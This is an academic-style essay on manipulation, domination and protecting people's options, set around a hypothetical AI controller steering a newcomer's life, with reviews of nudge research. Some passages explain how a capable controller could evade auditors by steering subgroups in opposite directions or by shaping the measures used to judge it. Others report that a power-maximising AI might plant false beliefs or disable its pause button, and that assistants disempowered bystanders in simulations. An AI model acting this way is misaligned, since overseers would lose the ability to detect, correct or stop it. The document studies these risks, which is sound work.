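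Suppose Nora could have arrived in the city with any of ten temperaments, all equally likely. Left to chance, four of them would have led her to a certain firm. A controller who studies her and adapts could bring her there with nine, the same four and five more. If she has one of the five, her life has gone differently because of what someone else wanted. If she has one of the four, the controller may have watched her head for the firm and done nothing, so her history could be exactly what chance would have produced. Her chance of ending up anywhere else would still have fallen from six in ten to one in ten. Whether that unused power wrongs her is a separate question from whether anyone manipulated her.

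### What a boundary rule would have to look at

The three letters are identical, and so is everything Nora sees, thinks and does after opening them. Critch's infiltration is zero at every firm, and so is exfiltration as long as nobody reads her mind. A more sensitive measure of what comes in through her senses would not distinguish the firms either, because the words are the same. Every account in the table still treats the commission firm differently from the neutral one, and the accounts differ on the paternalist firm because they differ on which motives matter.

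An intervention test does a little better. Changing what the director wanted would change the letter at the paternalist and commission firms, but the neutral director has no preferred result to change. The test could therefore identify the directors who are aiming at a result, but it could not distinguish the one who wants staff to have savings from the one who wants the secret payment.

Klenk's test considers why an influence was chosen, which neither kind of measure does. The bus timetable, which affects when Nora leaves home, and the gold stars both influence her strongly. If the timetable stopped matching the buses, an honest bus company would correct it, because it prints timetables to tell passengers when to leave. The app's controller would keep giving stars for left presses whether or not Nora had any reason to press left. The timetable and the stars were therefore chosen for different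 reasons, and that difference can be a fact about the controller even when nothing at Nora's boundary reveals it.

This offers some hope for AI controllers, because engineers can sometimes inspect how a system selects its actions. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries variations of a platform's interface and keeps those that increase purchases or votes for a candidate. The algorithm may have no intentions in the human sense, and then Wilkinson's account can assess only its designers. Klenk's account doesn't require intentions, so it can apply to a video recommender that selects for watching time. The recommender's function is to keep people watching, and its selections don't depend on whether a video gives the viewer a reason to watch. Klenk suggests that investigators could use causal models to check for this indifference, and a legal ban on manipulative design would also need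 a check of this kind.

However, the rule would then lose the neutrality about values that made boundaries attractive. Before observers can apply Klenk's test, they have to agree on what counts as revealing a reason, which Klenk leaves partly open. Suppose the controller seats a cheerful club member next to Nora in the café. One observer might say that this truthfully shows her what the club is like, and another that it takes advantage of her loneliness.

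## The view that the wrong lies in unchecked power over someone's surroundings

If Nora had found her own way to the firm her controller had in mind, the controller would only have watched, and nobody would have manipulated her. The political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, developed in *Republicanism* (1997) and *On the People's Terms* (2012), implies that she would still have been unfree because she depended on what the controller wanted.

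### The kindly master

Pettit's account goes back to ancient Rome, where the opposite of a free person was a slave. On this view, a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because he acts by permission and can do as he likes only while the master stays kind. He would count as free if freedom meant only that nobody interferes with your choices. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) describe nineteenth-century wives in the same way. Law and custom left even considerate husbands free to use force.

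Pettit calls this condition domination, which means being subject to a power to interfere that one cannot check, whether or not anyone uses it. For a person to be free, Pettit writes, all the doors must be open and there must be "no doorkeeper who can close a door—or jam it, or conceal it" (quoted in Hamilton 2025, *Digital Domination*).

Interference isn't always domination, either. A man who wants to drink less can give a friend the key to his drinks cabinet, on the understanding that the friend will return it a day after he asks. The friend interferes with his choices, but on terms he set. If the friend could keep the key for as long as seemed wise, the friend would dominate him, even if they acted purely out of concern. Pettit later made his standard stricter. In the 1997 book, a power doesn't dominate someone if its holder is forced to follow that person's interests, as that person sees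 them. In the 2012 book, the person must control the power for it not to dominate them.

A controller therefore dominates Nora if it rearranges her surroundings every day for her own good, or if it could do so but never does. A controller that works for her and stops when she tells it to doesn't dominate her, although it may interfere with her far more than one that never uses its power.

In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit counts it as interference to remove an option, replace it, misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. Removing an option can include setting the agenda, so keeping a job offer from Nora would count, but seating a friendly stranger beside her probably wouldn't. We can decide whether the controller dominates her without classifying each arrangement, because anyone who chooses which job offers reach her could also withhold them all. For the same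 reason, whether the staff could make the director change the form matters more than the motives of the three pension firms.

This view also covers controllers Nora has never heard of. Pettit contrasts it with Niko Kolodny's theory that the main wrong is being someone's inferior. For Kolodny, having more power than someone makes them your inferior only if the difference is somehow recognized between you, and both of you must be individual humans, so his theory would not cover a hidden company or AI. Pettit thinks people can be unfree without knowing it, though the agent dominating them must know that it has the power.

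That last condition raises the question of who dominates Nora if a simple recommendation program, which may not know anything, selects her feed. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that when the rules built into an AI coerce people, the primary coercer is whoever set the rules, and the AI is only the means. By the same reasoning, the company running the feed dominates Nora. Hamilton discusses a more hopeful argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who think algorithms could reduce domination by replacing officials' discretion, since algorithms have no will of their own. They add that people must be able to challenge the decisions, so that the algorithm doesn't just pass on its makers' will.

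Hamilton also points out that power can change behaviour before anyone uses it. A man shopping online for an engagement ring opens a private browser window in case advertisers spoil the surprise with targeted advertisements on his other devices. Nora can't take even this precaution, because she doesn't know about her controller.

### Nudges under public control

The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff applied this idea to libertarian paternalism, the theory that planners may steer people who remain free to opt out. In *Old wine in new casks* (2012), Grüne-Yanoff argues that such policies increase a government's arbitrary power over its citizens, so that "the mere mandate to enact these policies decreases liberty", even if officials never design a nudge. Grüne-Yanoff also rejects the usual justification, that nudges make people better off, because the notions of welfare behind it don't respect how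 subjective and varied people's values are.

Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, accepts that uncontrolled power is objectionable but thinks the public can control nudges, provided people can see them. He adopts a standard from Luc Bovens, by which a watchful person must be able to detect each nudge and understand its purpose with reasonable effort. Requiring a government only to announce the kind of nudge it uses would be too weak, since it could announce a programme of subliminal advertising and nobody would be able to spot the messages. Requiring everyone to notice every nudge would be too strict, because some people are absent-minded. A rearranged cafeteria meets Bovens's standard. Schmidt suspects that it is easier to understand than car-safety rules or European farm subsidies, which also shape what people can buy.

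The public must also keep control of a policy after it starts, not just agree to it once. For this, Schmidt relies on elections, courts, a free press and groups that specialise in watching particular parts of government. Pettit himself accepts nudges that are not unduly manipulative or deceptive.

Schmidt then argues that people who worry about domination may have reason to want more public nudging. Companies nudge people all the time, usually without disclosing how or answering to the public, so they already have the kind of power that Grüne-Yanoff feared. A government can replace a company's nudge, as with plain cigarette packets, or counteract it, as with traffic-light labels on food. It can also require stricter default privacy settings.

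This is a good answer to the claim that all nudging dominates. It is less clear that Nora controls a policy when she has one vote among a million. Pettit says that she can't demand more than an equal share of influence without dominating her fellow citizens. That seems right, but an equal share among a million voters is still very little influence. Schmidt's standard also suits arrangements that are the same for everyone, because one watchful diner can report a rearranged cafeteria to all the others. Nobody else can see what Nora's controller has arranged only for her.

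### Checking a controller that is far more capable

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to a superintelligent AI that wishes people well. Sparrow compares the people under it to the pets of kind owners. The AI would have to explain itself and listen to objections, and people who were still not convinced would have to be able to stop it.

People can stop someone who controls their surroundings only if they can detect, understand, contest and reverse what that person has arranged. Oversight of human institutions usually still works when one of these abilities is weak. A central bank's reasoning may be obscure, for example, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint a new one. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that such checks are independent only because the overseers can judge the institution's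 performance for themselves. If an AI is too capable for them to judge, the checks weaken together.

Detection would probably fail first. A controller who sets only a tenth of the stars in the two-button app raises Nora's share of left presses from 50% to about 54%. An auditor who saw only her presses would typically need several hundred of them for that shift to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. A person chooses a career too few times for an auditor to detect a similar shift in those choices.

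The auditor could study a million people instead, which would work if the controller pushed them all the same way. But suppose it pushes half of them left and half right, so that 54% of one group and 46% of the other choose left. The overall share is still 50%, as it would be without a controller. If each person chooses only once, the auditor needs the controller's records to tell the two groups apart.

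If an auditor has full access to those records, the most likely problem is failing to understand them. The records might show that the controller seated a club member beside Nora on Tuesday because of predictions about thousands of other people. Rost distinguishes opacity, which better tools might remove, from reasoning that no human could follow even with complete access. Such reasoning may be less of a problem here than it is for government in general. A passenger can tell that a taxi is going to the wrong town without knowing why the driver chose each street, and an auditor might similarly work out what a controller is aiming for without following every step. This only helps if the records state the aim accurately.

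To contest the arrangement, Nora's representatives would have to show how her life would have gone without it. Rost notes that a very capable agent changes the conditions such comparisons depend on, and can anticipate and shape the measures others use to judge it. For example, if a regulator judges the controller by how satisfied Nora is, the controller can arrange for her to be satisfied.

Reversal depends partly on practical power, since a legal right to override an AI is of little use if nobody can enforce it. Time also limits what can be reversed. A regulator could order the controller to stop, but couldn't give Nora back the two years or undo her friendships.

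A time limit might avoid some of these difficulties, because it applies whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. Rost describes the Roman dictators, who received full authority in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. A city could hand control of Nora's surroundings to someone else every six months. However, Roman society could enforce the limit because a dictator's advantage over everyone else was modest. People can also vote to extend a limit.

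If Nora and her neighbours vote for an extension, they seem to have exercised control. Pettit allows people to hold control in reserve, like a rider who lets a horse wander but would pull on the reins if it went the wrong way. Likewise, Nora could have control while staying silent, as long as she would object if something went wrong. But her idea of what counts as wrong comes partly from her friends, her feed and the alternatives she has seen, all of which the controller arranged, so the controller helps determine when she would object.

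### Whether enough people could always combine

In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) thinks that nobody could ever have the freedom Pettit describes. He imagines a slave with three masters. Any two of them could overpower the slave together, but none could do it alone. All three are benevolent and have no plans to combine. The slave still depends on their goodwill and would still be wise to stay on good terms with them. If one kind master dominates a slave, three such masters seem to as well.

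Simpson's more realistic case involves a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste system, who takes water from a well that higher castes also use. Suppose everyone in the village has sincerely rejected caste. The other villagers could still attack him together, and only their moral convictions prevent it, which Pettit's theory doesn't count as a check. Everyone who lives among other people is in this position, including presidents and generals. The police can't solve the problem because they could join the attack. Pettit can't easily deny that unorganised groups have such powers, because he relies on the people's power to rise up together to keep the state under control.

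Lovett and Pettit reply that a group doesn't have a power just because its members could use it if they combined. They describe a woman who runs through a park every evening, past houses where any two residents could attack her if they joined forces. Even if two of them secretly wanted to, they couldn't do it without knowing that the other was willing and agreeing on where and when to meet. In a healthy society, it is risky to ask others whether they would take part. By contrast, white customers in a café in the segregated American South could dominate a black customer without planning anything, because each knew that the others would help to throw him out.

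The reply works well for strangers in a park, but it is less satisfying for the three masters, who could easily reach an agreement. Lovett and Pettit accept that the slave might have good reason to fear the masters before they have the power to dominate him. But the need to please powerful people was one of the main reasons for caring about domination, and here the slave has that need without being dominated. Moen, in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, concludes that republican freedom might be possible, but that its requirement of protection is too vague to say for certain.

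In Nora's case, the reply is more worrying than the objection, because shared knowledge and a plan both depend on who meets whom and what they read, and her controller arranges those things. It could bring together people who wished her harm. It could also keep apart the citizens who might resist it, so that each thought nobody else minded. Pettit's final safeguard against the state is the people's power to combine, which would offer little protection against a controller like this. Rost suggests having several AIs check one another, though they might combine too.

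### Whether the view condemns mere capability

Another objection is that the theory treats the ability to do harm as a wrong in itself. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, raises this against Sparrow by imagining a perfectly good God who always knows and does what is best. Nobody could overthrow or control such a God, so by Sparrow's reasoning it would dominate everyone. Anyone who would still be glad for it to exist has to reject part of Sparrow's argument. Luck suggests that the loss of freedom under a friendly AI might not be so bad either.

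Republicans can reply that they don't object to every capability. Pettit asks for adequate rather than complete security, and only in choices that matter for living well, such as where to live and whom to associate with. People have enough of it when they can look one another in the eye without reason to fear each other's power. A shopkeeper's power over what sits at eye level doesn't threaten that. Power must also be more or less ready to use before it counts as domination, so an AI with no access to Nora's feed, street or job offers doesn't dominate her, however capable it is. The gap in capability seems dangerous mainly when the AI has such access or could easily get it, though Rost thinks domination is inherent in the gap.

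Lovett and Pettit also deny that the theory ignores probability. They want a powerful party to be unlikely to succeed if it tried to interfere, no matter how unlikely it is to try. Suppose one controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning against Nora, and nothing would stop it. Another has a 1 in 10 chance, but checks would stop it 99 times out of 100. The risk that a controller turns on her and succeeds is 1 in 1,000 in both cases, but on Lovett and Pettit's view, Nora is freer under the second controller.

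That preference makes practical sense for AI. People can test checks to some extent, but they have little basis for judging whether the chance that a far more capable system will turn against them is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. Luck's God is different because its goodness is certain and permanent. Sparrow insists that an AI guaranteed never to want to harm people would still dominate them if it could harm them, but admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. Much of what is wrong with the kindly master does seem to be that his kindness could end.

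## The view that the range of options is what needs protecting

A person can lose control of their life even if nobody has power over them. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz imagines a man who falls into a pit and spends the rest of his life there. He has enough to eat and isn't in much pain, but he can hardly move and can't call for help. He can decide little more than whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear. Raz also imagines a woman alone on a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her constantly. Staying alive takes all her strength and ingenuity, so she never gets to think about anything else.

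No other person has coerced, deceived or touched either of them. Both still make choices, but Raz argues that neither is autonomous, because the man's choices are all trivial and the woman's are all about survival. For Raz, an autonomous person is part author of his or her own life. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists his three conditions for this: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, describes the second condition as having enough "significant life options" to choose from. Independence rules out coercion and manipulation by other people.

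Raz therefore never thought that a good range of options was enough. But protecting options is attractive in practice because an inspector could find out which jobs Nora might have had without knowing anything about the controller's motives.

### How wide a range is wide enough

Suppose Nora could get any of eight jobs in the city, and the controller lets only two reach her. Raz's test for an adequate range is whether her options let her "exercise all the capacities human beings have innate drive to exercise". People have drives to move around, use their senses and imagination, feel affection and occupy their minds, among others. With two decent jobs, some friends and a café, Nora's options probably pass. So the controller could hide most of the city from her and still leave her an adequate range.

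In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall thinks this test is too weak. The Old Order Amish, a religious community that keeps apart from modern life, would seem to pass it, although Wall doubts that the community gives its members enough options for autonomy. The test also concerns drives that all humans share, but people differ in what they need. Wall's example is a man who has built his life around a family farm. If the market destroys family farms, he may no longer be able to live on his own terms, however many other jobs are open to him. If Nora were a cellist and the six hidden jobs were the only ones in orchestras, having two others left would hardly matter.

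Wall would replace the adequate range with the best range a person can have, consistent with other people's fair claims. By that standard, the controller needs a reason to hide even one job Nora would have liked. But the best range isn't always the largest. Some options tempt people away from plans they care about, and people sometimes want to close off options themselves, for example by marrying. A controller that kept a betting shop off Nora's street might be helping her live as she wants.

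Raz goes further and holds that autonomy is valuable only when used to pursue what is good, so a person who loses a bad option loses nothing that matters. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* calls this claim too strong, and Wall argues that some people can't have an adequate range of options without some bad ones. If Raz were right, the controller could remove anything it correctly judged worthless, and Nora would have to trust its judgement.

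If options are what needs protecting, it also matters less who removed them. Wall argues that interference by other people, as opposed to natural obstacles, affects the value of someone's options less than most writers think. This fits the man in the pit, who is no better off for having fallen by accident. It means that Nora's loss is much the same whether a controller hides six jobs or a recession destroys them, which is close to the opposite of Pettit's view. That seems right about what she can do with her life, but it leaves out any complaint she might have against the controller.

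### Counting options

A rule that protects the range of options has to say when one range is larger than another. Economists have studied this by treating each range as a menu and asking which menu gives more freedom. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, start from three axioms:

- Any two menus with one item each give the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
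- A menu with two items gives more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

They prove that counting the items is the only consistent ranking that satisfies all three axioms. Suppose one menu for getting to work contains only a train and another only a blue bus. The two menus tie by the first axiom, and by the third they still tie when a red bus is added to both, so a train and a red bus give the same freedom as a blue bus and a red bus. Swapping items one at a time in this way shows that all menus of the same size tie. The second and third axioms then put any longer menu above any shorter one.

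But if the two buses follow the same route at the same time, the train and the red bus surely give more choice than the two buses. The third axiom causes this problem, because how much the red bus adds depends on which options are already available. A controller could replace Nora's eight different jobs with nine almost identical ones at a single firm, and she would rank as freer. Pattanaik and Xu call counting "naive".

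The economist Amartya Sen rejected the first axiom. Nora seems to have more freedom if she can only walk home than if she can only hop home on one leg, because she would choose to walk. Sen concluded that judgements about freedom have to take preferences into account. That is a problem in Nora's case because the controller helped form her preferences. It could teach her to dislike six of the jobs and then remove them without seeming to reduce her freedom much.

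Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had already suggested using the preferences a reasonable person might have in someone's position, which the controller can't change so easily. An option then adds freedom only if some reasonable person would prefer it to everything else on the menu. If Nora can only hop, adding walking makes her freer, but if she can only walk, adding hopping doesn't. So walking alone gives more freedom than hopping alone, which contradicts the first axiom. Anyone who accepts their proposal must give up that axiom and decide who counts as reasonable.

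In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the philosopher Ian Carter measures freedom without considering people's preferences. He argues that freedom has value beyond the value of the particular things people are free to do, partly because nobody knows what they will want later. He measures how much physical action is open to a person, including which actions they could combine. A second bus on the same route would add little, since riding either bus involves nearly the same movement. This handles near-identical options quite well, but the physical size of an action is a poor guide to its importance. For example, accepting a job may matter a great deal to someone, though it takes only a signature.

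### Measuring control in bits

Researchers in artificial life, who build simple simulated creatures, have a measure that avoids both preferences and physical size. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a single quantity that would be useful to any creature. A bacterium does better with more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher status and a person with more money, and they suggest that all three gain more options. Counting possible actions would not be enough, because different actions can have the same result. They therefore measure how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses:

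Empowerment = max I( A ; S )

Here A is the sequence of actions Nora takes over a chosen number of steps, S is what she senses at the end, and I is mutual information, as in Critch's measures. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions, including ways she never would. Infiltration concerns influence on Nora, while empowerment concerns her influence on the world, to the extent that she can sense the results.

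Suppose each of the eight jobs is hers if she accepts it. If she picked one at random, with equal chances, an observer could tell from the job she ended up in which of the eight she had accepted. That is log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, and no other way of choosing gives more, so her empowerment is 3 bits. If the controller has the other six employers turn her down, two outcomes remain and her empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit, though Critch's measures could stay at zero throughout.

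Suppose all eight jobs are available, but one is the default and 95% of people in her position end up in it. Her empowerment is still 3 bits, because she could choose any of the eight. Measuring empowerment therefore detects curation but not nudging.

Effective empowerment drops the maximum and uses the choices people actually make. It is about 0.43 bits if the other 5% of people are spread evenly over the remaining seven jobs. It falls when the default works, but it would also be 0.43 bits if there were no default and 95% of people liked that job best, so it can't distinguish a nudge from a popular job.

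Curation can also leave empowerment unchanged. If the controller only hides the six advertisements, and those employers would still hire Nora if she walked in, all eight actions remain possible and her empowerment is still 3 bits. She will probably never take six of them, because she doesn't know they would work.

In the two-button app, steering even raises Nora's empowerment. When stars come at random, her presses don't affect whether she gets one, so her empowerment over the stars is zero. When the controller rewards every left press and no right press, her choice of button determines whether she gets a star, and her empowerment is one bit. She has gained real control, since she can now have a star whenever she wants one, and the controller uses that control to steer her.

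Near-copies are still a problem, though less of one than for Pattanaik and Xu. Klyubin and colleagues consider turning a page with the left hand or the right. These count as one action if only the visible page matters, and as two if the reader also feels which hand moved. The two buses count as one option if S records only where Nora gets off, and as two if it also records the colour of her seat. Someone has to choose the level of detail. Once they have, if each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes.

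### AI that tries to widen people's options

A measure of options can also serve as a goal for an AI. Most assistants have to guess what a person wants, and a wrong guess can make them unhelpful. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment instead. A robot that doesn't know which room someone wants to enter can still open the doors. Empowerment takes a lot of computation to measure, so they used a less demanding substitute based on how widely outcomes vary when actions are random. They described their method as the first to use the idea successfully with real people. Unsurprisingly, it did no better than an assistant that already knew the person's goal.

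Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace empowerment with a measure that allows for habits, mistakes and missing information. For each goal g that a person might have, V(g) is the probability that they would achieve it if they wanted it. The person's power, in bits, is then

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

The exponent can be any number above 1, and Heitzig and Potham use 2 in their experiment. If Nora could get whichever of the eight jobs she wanted, each V would be 1 and her power would be 3 bits, the same as her empowerment. Squaring gives more weight to jobs she can get reliably. If she could choose only between two coin tosses, each deciding between a different pair of jobs, V would be one half for each of the four jobs and her power would be zero.

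This measure can distinguish a default that overrides what people want from a job that is popular. Suppose that, whichever job Nora wants, inattention leaves her in the default job 94% of the time, and otherwise she gets the job she wants. If people's wants are spread evenly over the eight jobs, about 95% of people end up in the default. Her V is 1 for the default job and 0.06 for each of the others, so her power falls from 3 bits to about 0.04. If 95% of people had wanted that job, and everyone could get the job they wanted, her power would still be 3 bits.

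This measure of power doesn't detect steering that changes what people want, which penalties on changing preferences are meant to discourage. If Nora comes to want the default job because all her new friends work there, she could still have had any other job if she had wanted it, so her measured power is unchanged. The measure also depends on the AI's own model of her habits. Heitzig and Potham warn that faulty training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, leading to "wishful thinking" about how much power people have.

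An AI that maximised this measure would itself curate people's options. People make more mistakes with longer menus, so the AI would offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β describes how reliably the person picks what they want and ζ is the exponent in the formula. With both set to 2, the best menu has six items. If the item Nora wanted was on the menu, she would pick it about 60% of the time, and her power would be 1.1 bits. With forty items, she would succeed only 16% of the time, and her power would be close to zero.

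The formula determines how many options to offer but not which ones. There are nearly four million ways to choose six items from forty, and if each item satisfies a different goal, all of those menus get the same score. An AI with any other reason to prefer one menu could offer it to Nora without getting a lower score. Protecting the size of her range therefore leaves the AI plenty of room to steer her by choosing which options are in it.

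Heitzig and Potham tested the approach in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separated a simulated human from a green square. The robot didn't know that the human wanted to reach the square. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the robot's goal can produce helpful behaviour in a simple case with one person and one obstacle.

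They also found that such an AI might give people false beliefs about what others will do, if this helped people achieve more of their goals, and might disable its own pause button if it judged itself very useful to them. They suggest penalizing the AI for the gap between what people believe about one another and what is true. This would address the false beliefs but would not stop the AI from curating people's options.

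People can also lose options by losing the ability to use them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) describes radiologists who rely on AI until they can no longer work well without it. They may still read scans unaided, but fewer people can do it. The paper argues that designers should build AI systems to preserve human agency. An AI that looked only a few steps ahead could miss this loss of skill until the skill was gone.

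### When one person's options cost another's

Many people share Nora's street, and giving one person more options can leave others with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated five-by-five grids, each with a user, a bystander and an AI assistant. The user and bystander moved towards goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached, and boxes and walls could block their way. The researchers trained the assistant to help only the user, either by raising the user's effective empowerment or by inferring the user's goal and acting on it. They measured the bystander's effective empowerment three steps ahead and compared it with its level when the assistant acted at random.

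For each of four kinds of assistant, the table gives the share of 100 generated layouts in which the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to pursue the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
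| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper's definition counts any fall, however small, so the rates near one half are less striking than the 96%. That figure came from assistants that pursued the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistants that maximised empowerment assumed in their planning that the bystander would move at random, so they had less reason to freeze anyone.

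Freezing someone resembles grabbing their wrist, and a rule against crossing boundaries would probably forbid it. The other ways of disempowering the bystander needed no contact. Some assistants stood on the bystander's goal, and others arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box but learned to leave it there, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. The bystander was in much the same position as Raz's man in the pit would be if someone stood at the top with no reason to help him.

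Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In 52% of the 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment. It made no significant difference in the rest. The user achieved significantly fewer goals as a result.

A plain sum also allows one person's large gain to offset another's total loss. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that prevents this when the loss leaves someone with only one sure option. Each person contributes −2^(−W) to the total, so someone who drops from two sure options to one goes from −0.5 to −1. Anyone else who already has at least two sure options would add less than 0.5 to the total, however many more they get, so no single such gain can offset the loss. The protection is weaker when the person losing options still has at least two.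 Cutting Nora from eight jobs to two would lower the total by 0.375, and giving another person eight jobs instead of two would raise it by the same amount.

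## How strongly arranged surroundings change what people do

An AI that shows Nora six jobs out of forty can choose which six. How much power this gives it over her depends on how much people's surroundings change what they do. Researchers have tested ordinary nudges in hundreds of trials, but they have run far fewer experiments with surroundings that a computer tunes to each person, which are closer to what Nora's controller does.

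### What the average nudge achieves

The best-known estimate comes from Mertens and colleagues, who in 2022 combined more than 440 effects from over 200 studies of choice architecture. They found an average effect of d = 0.43, which means that the averages for people with and without a nudge differed by 0.43 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. If behaviour follows a bell curve, the average nudged person is ahead of about 67% of people without a nudge, compared with 50% if nudges did nothing.

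Publication bias probably inflates this estimate. Journals prefer striking results, and small studies often produce them only because chance exaggerates the effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data by combining statistical models. Some models estimate how likely journals are to publish each kind of result, and others estimate how much effects shrink as studies become more precise. The average effect fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they kept only the most precise estimate from each study.

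The paper's title somewhat overstates its results. The full data supported the hypothesis that nudges have no average effect about as well as the hypothesis that they have some. The most precise estimates favoured some average effect by about three to one, which is weak evidence.

The corrected averages also differed by type of nudge. They were practically zero for nudges that give people information, such as how much water their neighbours use, and for those that help people follow through, such as reminders. The estimate was 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, for nudges that change the structure of a choice, including defaults and the effort each option takes. Nora's controller works mostly on structure, so the estimate most relevant to her is one of the least certain.

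Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got average effects of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million people, in which a small positive average became indistinguishable from zero after correction. Among studies of messages that tell people how others behave, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* found too many positive results in the least precise ones, which is a common sign of the same bias.

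Statistical corrections rely on assumptions about which results are missing. A more direct method is to study a complete set of trials. For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos obtained all the trials run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test nudges for governments. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. In trials published in academic journals, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 8.7 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 26% to 35%. In the nudge units' trials, the average rise was 1.4 points, from about 17.5% to 19%. DellaVigna and Linos attribute roughly 70% of the difference to selective publication, which small academic studies made worse, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves.

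Most of the people DellaVigna and Linos asked to forecast the nudge units' results guessed too high, although people who design nudges for a living were almost exactly right. A rise of 1.4 percentage points is useful to a government that sends a million letters, but an effect that small would give someone little control over Nora's life.

### Why the average understates a selective controller

These averages mix very different things. On the research blog Data Colada, critics chose the d = 0.43 figure as a typical example of what goes wrong in meta-analysis. *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022) similarly argues that averages like the 8.7 points include invalid tests and combine results that can't sensibly be compared. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) adds that the effect of a specific nudge can't be inferred from an average, because nudges certainly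 don't all have the same effect.

The spread around the average matters a lot to a controller. With a severe correction for publication bias, Szaszi and colleagues report an average effect of 0.08, with 95% of effects within 1.00 of that average. If the effects follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.51, so roughly a quarter of nudges would have a larger effect than the original estimate of 0.43, and more than four in ten would backfire.

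A government office that picks one nudge and sends it to everyone can expect roughly the average effect. But a company that tries ten nudges, measures each accurately and keeps the best would expect an effect of about 0.87. That figure is certainly too optimistic, because publication bias probably causes much of the apparent spread, as Szaszi and colleagues acknowledge. If the true spread were only a quarter as wide, the best of ten would have an effect of about 0.28, still more than three times the average. The company also needs enough people to tell the best nudge from one that did well by chance. A large platform has enough, but a controller interested only in Nora would have to learn from other people who resemble her.

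Small average effects are therefore more reassuring about ordinary nudges than about a controller who can experiment. They also matter to both sides of the ethical debate, which *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* discusses. A nudge that barely changes what people do can't take much control from them or do them much good.

### Defaults and disclosure

Szaszi and colleagues are generally pessimistic about nudges but make an exception for defaults. Initial membership in one pension plan rose 37 points after automatic enrolment, far more than the nudge units' average of 1.4 points. Changing how much effort a choice takes also seems to work better than changing the information people are given. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites an analysis of healthy eating in which making good food easier to reach had a larger effect than nutrition labels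 or attractive pictures.

Figures on initial membership don't measure the long-run effect on savings. An employee who joins a plan by default may leave the firm two years later and withdraw the money, or might have joined without a default a year later. Either would make the effect on lifetime savings smaller than a 37-point jump in membership suggests. The effect of a default can't shrink in these ways when the choice is made once and can't be reversed.

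*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that how strongly people respond to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours. According to the review, the response does not depend on whether they have been told about the nudge, or on whether they are deciding quickly or deliberately. The evidence so far is therefore against critics of hidden steering, who would expect a default to weaken once people know about it.

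That last finding is reassuring about some kinds of steering. If the default mainly helps people who meant to save anyway, the paternalist pension firm is overriding fewer of its staff than you would guess from its membership figures, and a controller would find it harder to make someone act against settled wishes. Nora is less protected, because she was a newcomer with few settled wishes. The effect of disclosure may also depend on what is disclosed. Staff might well ignore a notice that a default exists but act on one revealing that the director gets a secret payment for each member.

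### Rewards tuned by a model of the chooser

The calculation about Nora's two buttons assumed that a controller knew her habits exactly and set every reward. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tried something similar on real people, using a program that had to learn their habits from data and work within a budget.

People chose between a left and a right square on a screen 100 times. After each choice they saw a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, a program set the left square, the right square, both or neither to pay. The program was meant to make people choose a target square fixed in advance. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it couldn't reward only the target.

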